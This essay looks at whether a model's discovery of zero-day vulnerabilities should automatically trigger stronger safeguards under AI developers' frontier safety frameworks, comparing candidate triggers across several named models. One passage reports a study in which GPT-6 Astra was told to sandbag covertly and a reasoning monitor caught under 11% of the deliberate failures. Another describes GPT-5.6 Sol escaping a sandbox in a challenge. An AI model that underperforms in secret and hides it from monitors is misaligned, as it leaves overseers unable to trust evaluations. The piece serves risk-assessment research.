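Most developers' frameworks mention zero-days, but none of the main ones requires new safeguards on the basis of a single find. The Frontier Model Forum calls zero-day discovery a "critical escalation point" and reports that nearly every member treats it as a major marker. Microsoft, for instance, lists the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as one way a model could reach its High level. But the Forum also advises developers to use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because one result is unlikely to be conclusive.

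That advice is sensible, but it lets a developer keep gathering evidence for as long as it likes. A trigger would prevent this by setting in advance the consequence of a certain kind of find. The case for a trigger is good if the find must come with a working exploit, but poor if any zero-day would be enough, because AI systems have been finding zero-days since at least 2024.

### What a find has that a score lacks

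Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that a model may succeed on a public flaw partly by recalling it, but can't find a confirmed zero-day that way. A zero-day find also removes the need to argue about what a benchmark score means for real attacks.

A find is also harder to fake than a failure, because other people can check an exploit by reproducing it. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can sandbag covertly, not that it is inclined to. The result still weakens the case for rule-out tests,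 which treat a model's failure as reassurance. However, a trigger based on finds would also miss a model that hid its ability.

Outsiders can also check a find without access to the model, since the software's maintainers can reproduce the flaw. The public may have to wait months for the details, but a regulator or auditor could ask the maintainers in confidence.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities for which developers might prepare and make commitments in advance. Such tripwires let a developer decide what to do before it has a finished model and a launch date. OpenAI had less than four weeks between saying it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and giving Astra that rating. A trigger based on earlier finds would have given it more time. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from June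 2026, argues that the latest models' abilities "should not have come as a surprise", given the trend. If so, developers could have used the weaker finds of earlier models to forecast those abilities.

### Fuzzers and the "net new" criterion

One objection is that fuzzers find zero-days too, and nobody restricts access to fuzzers. OpenAI's criteria seem to support this objection, since OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021.

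SQLite, the database engine in which Google's Big Sleep agent made its first find, is a good test case because people had attacked it successfully before. *Exploring and Exploiting the SQLite*, a talk at the HITB security conference, describes how researchers found five vulnerabilities in the engine in November 2018. The following year they found seven more by fuzzing and by reading the code themselves, and could chain some of them to run code in Chrome. Big Sleep found one flaw in 2024 and did not produce a working attack.

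According to SC Media, the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer designed for the specific target would be at least as effective as its agent. But Google Project Zero notes that neither OSS-Fuzz nor SQLite's own tests, both already in use, had caught the flaw, and SC Media reports that 150 processor-hours of further fuzzing also failed to find it. The team attributed this to how the available fuzzers were set up and to the standard tool having already found most of what it could in SQLite.

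So a lone zero-day would fail the "net new" test, but evaluators don't have to apply that test to each find. OpenAI uses it to decide which categories of danger to track, and cybersecurity has already qualified. OpenAI wrote a comparison with the tools of 2021 into its High threshold for biology, but not into its cyber thresholds.

The criterion also concerns the harm as a whole, including whether someone could cause it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Finding one flaw in SQLite doesn't meet that test, but producing hundreds of Linux exploits in a single run, at about $1,280 each, might. At the rate Ablon and Bogart assumed, $1,280 would pay a human exploit developer for just over a day and a half. The "net new" criterion is therefore a good argument against a trigger that any zero-day can set off, and for one based on scale or cost.

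### How much should one find change a verdict?

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a University of California, Berkeley paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), argues against yes-or-no cut-offs in general. It recommends that developers estimate probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each variable (such as a model's skill at writing exploits) has a probability that depends on the variables linked to it.

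The kind of find matters because a find is strong evidence of danger only if a safer model would be much less likely to make it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is over a dangerous threshold. If a dangerous model would certainly find some zero-day in testing, and a safer model would do so 80% of the time, a find raises the estimate only to about 12%. If a dangerous model would build a complete, unaided attack on a hardened product in 60% of tests, and a safer model in 2%, seeing that attack raises the estimate from 10% to about 77%.

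These numbers are invented, and the method is hard to apply without real ones. Nobody knows how often safer models produce such finds, because developers rarely report how many attempts they made. Jackson and colleagues work through an example about phishing, not vulnerability discovery. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses tests of hacking ability to estimate risk, but warns that its estimates are highly uncertain because the sample is small and the evidence fragmentary. A trigger is cruder than this kind of estimate, but a developer could apply it now.

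Jackson and colleagues also think current thresholds focus too much on novel threats and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary attacks. This is a serious problem for a zero-day trigger, since most of the extra exploitation so far seems to have used N-days. A developer would still need a separate threshold for N-day exploitation.

### Severity, human help and near misses

Severity ratings are unreliable, as the argument over the Dolby flaw showed, and a trigger that depended on them would lead to similar disputes. The trigger could instead depend on what the exploit achieves, such as running commands on a server without a password. Apple already rewards human researchers on that basis.

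It is also better to judge the whole attack than to judge each flaw separately. Epoch AI reports that two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw Claude Mythos Preview combine low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. A trigger that counted only severe flaws could miss a severe attack built from minor ones.

Human help is harder to account for. The Big Sleep team gave its agent a starting point and had it look for variants of earlier flaws, which Google Project Zero considered a better fit for the language models of the time than open-ended research. The agent deserves credit for the discovery, but the team did part of the work by choosing where to look. For Astra, OpenAI banned its experts from contributing ideas, so it is much clearer how much of the work the AI did.

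Evaluators should subtract human help if they worry about a model attacking on its own. If they worry about criminals using the model, they should measure how much better the criminals do with it than without it, since the criminals will be contributing their own skills. Jackson and colleagues similarly complain that thresholds often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. A ban on expert help therefore suits OpenAI's Critical threshold, which includes the phrase "without human intervention", but it could make a model look less useful to a skilled attacker than it is.

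It can also be unclear whether a bug counts as a zero-day. Irregular asked GPT-5.6 Sol to escape from a sandboxed program. In the program's source code, Sol found a bug fix that a developer had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the bug. Sol built an exploit chain and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. Users had to wait four days for a release that contained the fix.

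Irregular calls this an "ε-day", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It isn't strictly a zero-day, because the maintainers knew about the bug, but it would have been almost as useful to an attacker, since nobody using the released version was protected. A trigger should probably include flaws like this. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report no zero-days from a model that can break into systems running the released version during those four days.

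### Defenders' access and the incentive to stop looking

Triggering safeguards whenever a model finds a real zero-day could harm the people those safeguards are meant to protect. The Frontier Model Forum testified that agents able to detect zero-days in critical software benefit society when used responsibly, and extra safeguards take away some of that benefit. Ordinary Sol completed only 1.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security requests.

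But safeguards triggered by a zero-day find don't have to restrict everyone. A developer could require vetting and monitoring for building exploits while leaving people free to search their own code, though maintainers without vetted access would still lack working demonstrations of the bugs they find. A developer that refused all security work after its model's first zero-day find would surely do more harm than good.

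The effect on developers' incentives is more worrying. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies may prefer safety tests that are too lax, because their models are less likely to fail them. Outside testers have a similar incentive if companies prefer to hire those with easier tests. A zero-day trigger would be especially easy to avoid, because a developer could choose not to test its model on real software.

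At present, developers mostly have an incentive to publicize their models' finds, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic advertise them when they launch security products. If a dramatic find delayed the launch instead, the company would have a reason to run fewer searches, stop investigating once it had a crash, or give a person too much credit for the find.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, found that the US government had no clear place for developers to send voluntary reports about dangerous capabilities, and no deadlines for sending them. There was also no clear way to settle disagreements between evaluators and developers about how serious a finding was. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since signed testing agreements with several companies, but an agreement to test a model does not by itself create a duty to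 report the findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a partial remedy called a safe harbour. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can get a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The idea needs adapting here, because finding a zero-day isn't a violation. Companies would fear a delayed launch, which immunity from a fine wouldn't prevent.

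Requiring developers to look for zero-days would address the incentive not to look more directly. Before releasing a new model, each developer would have to spend a minimum budget searching an agreed list of real products, so it couldn't avoid the trigger by not looking. It could still use a poor set-up, so outside testers would have to approve the tools as well as the budget. Once a model is public, anyone can run their own search and embarrass a company that reported nothing, but that is too late if the model should never have been released, and it doesn't work for models that stay inside the company.

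### Four triggers applied to five systems

The arguments are easier to judge against actual models. Consider four possible triggers:

- any find: a zero-day that someone other than the model confirms
- severe exploit: a zero-day for which the model builds an exploit giving serious unauthorised access
- unaided chain: a complete attack on the stable release of a hardened product, with no human guidance
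- low cost: severe exploits for zero-days at $3,000 or less each, including the cost of failed runs

The $3,000 figure adapts a rule that Jackson and colleagues quote from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming. A model can reach Magic's threshold by cutting an expert attacker's cost of discovering new zero-days at least tenfold. Ablon and Bogart estimated the cost of a human-built exploit at just under $30,000, so a tenfold cut would bring it to about $3,000.

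In the table, "unsettled" means that the public record doesn't give an answer.

| System | Any find | Severe exploit | Unaided chain | Low cost | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | Yes, October 2024 | No exploit reported | No exploit reported | No exploit reported | No published verdict on the agent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, early 2026 | Unsettled | None reported | Unsettled | General release, with no cyber threshold in its scaling policy |
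| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, by April 2026 | Yes, by April 2026 | Probably, by April 2026 | Unsettled | Withheld in April 2026, by judgement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | Not in OpenAI's pre-release tests | Unsettled | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, by September 2026 | Yes, by September 2026 | Yes, by September 2026 | Unsettled | Critical, 1 September 2026 |

All five would have set off a trigger for any find, the first of them 18 months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The first was an agent that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, as Willison notes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, and SQLite's developers fixed the flaw it found before the faulty code reached a release. Restricting Gemini 1.5 Pro over a flaw that never endangered a user would have been hard to defend. A trigger limited to released software would not have been set off until July 2025, by Big Sleep's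 second SQLite find, for which Google's threat analysts had probably narrowed the search. Either way, nearly every good model would set off the trigger, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

Mythos Preview would have met the severe-exploit trigger in April, and Sol would have met it at release. Sol found a database flaw that let someone with a read-only account run commands on the server, and Irregular estimated that finding and exploiting it would take an experienced person several days. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the flaws Sol found, so it might well have met the trigger first. Opus 4.6 is a borderline case because it twice exploited flaws it had found in Firefox, but only in a JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defences.

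The effect of this trigger would have depended on which safeguards it required. OpenAI already applied its High safeguards to Sol, so a trigger for those would have made no difference. A trigger for Critical safeguards would have held back Sol and perhaps GPT-5.5.

The unaided-chain trigger matches the developers' decisions best. It includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld, and Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, and it leaves out Sol. But the match is weak support for the trigger, because OpenAI based Astra's rating largely on this kind of attack. Two of the cells are also debatable, since outsiders couldn't check Mythos Preview's browser chain, and Astra moved its exploit to the stable release only after experts asked it to. The larger drawback is that the trigger comes so late that the developer needs its best safeguards at once.

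The low-cost column is mostly blank because developers rarely publish the total cost of a search. Anthropic did publish it for its search of OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000. Seven severe exploits would have been enough to meet the trigger, but Anthropic reported several dozen findings without saying how many were severe. Irregular compares Astra's costs with Sol's but gives no dollar figures.

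The calculation is possible for GPT-6 Cyber, which isn't in the table. Its Linux run cost $1.2 million and produced 948 exploits, some for flaws that were already public. At $3,000 each, the run would meet the trigger if 400 of the exploits were for real zero-days. About 630 of the flaws were not under public discussion, so the model probably qualifies if taking over a machine from an ordinary user's account counts as severe.

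A developer could set the trigger at a success rate instead of a price, such as solving 10% of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, although some of those don't need a zero-day. Sol scored 9.6% in one round and 15% in the next, so the same model would have been below the trigger and then above it.

### Security as a contest of spending

Some people think price is the right thing to measure anyway. Drew Breunig noticed that Mythos Preview did better in the UK AI Security Institute's tests the more the institute spent on tokens (Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). If that continues, Breunig argues, defenders will have to spend more on finding the exploits in a system than attackers spend on using them.

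AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* supports the premise. The institute ran seven models on two simulated networks with different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. The tests involved whole attacks on planted flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about zero-days.

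If Breunig is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a model can find a zero-day without asking how much someone is willing to pay. The expected cost of a find is the price of one run divided by the chance that it succeeds. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost about $20 each, and one of them found the 27-year-old flaw, so that flaw alone cost about $20,000 to find. A better model that found it once in a hundred runs, at the same price per run, would cut the cost to $2,000. So would a model no better than Anthropic's that cost $2 a run. Either change would help an attacker equally, and a trigger based on cost would cover both, but a test of ability would detect only the first.

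Meta has already moved in this direction. One of its threat scenarios, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, concerns flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. It covers a model that finds and exploits such flaws for much less than the black-market price.

Developers set the prices of their own models, so a discount could set off a cost trigger, and a developer could avoid one by charging more. Measuring computing power instead of dollars would help, though it would ignore real price cuts that benefit attackers. Cost per find also leaves out defenders. Willison notes that people who use the same open-source library can share the cost of checking it, which favours defenders. But somebody still has to fix the vulnerabilities they find, and maintainers are already far behind.

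### Smaller steps for weaker evidence

Developers can respond to a find without applying their strictest safeguards, and OpenAI already responds to risk in stages. It rated Sol below Critical but still released it in phases with stronger safeguards, reasoning that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might combine a model with other tools. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI expanded its testing and added security controls.

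Its framework also provides for "deep dives", closer investigations such as attacks by human experts or tests by outside organisations. The Safety Advisory Group can order one whenever it wants more evidence, but no particular find requires it to.

A framework could add that obligation and match each response to the strength of the evidence. Any confirmed zero-day would lead to a deep dive and a report to an outside body, both by a fixed deadline. A severe exploit would require outside review before general release, and people who want to build exploits would have to be vetted for access. An unaided exploit chain would trigger the strictest safeguards immediately, even during development and even if evaluators still disagreed about whether two products count as "many".

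Under this scheme, Google would have had to do some extra testing after Big Sleep's first find, but no user would have lost access. Sol would have needed an outside review, which Irregular had in effect already done. OpenAI would have had to apply the strictest safeguards to Astra as soon as the browser chain worked, without waiting for its leadership to agree on a rating.

The scheme relies heavily on the reviewers. If developers choose and pay them, the reviewers have the same reason to be lenient as any other hired testers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that governments and philanthropists should support this kind of work, regardless of how much the companies do themselves.

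The search should also continue after release. *Hephaestus* (2026), a paper on using AI to do security research, argues for treating the discovery of hidden flaws as an ongoing process rather than a series of one-off demonstrations. OpenAI's framework treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do. Sol's 166 Linux exploits, for example, needed a better pipeline. If a find after release triggers safeguards, a developer that hosts its model can tighten access the same day, but one that has published the weights can't, so it would have to do its most intensive searching before release.
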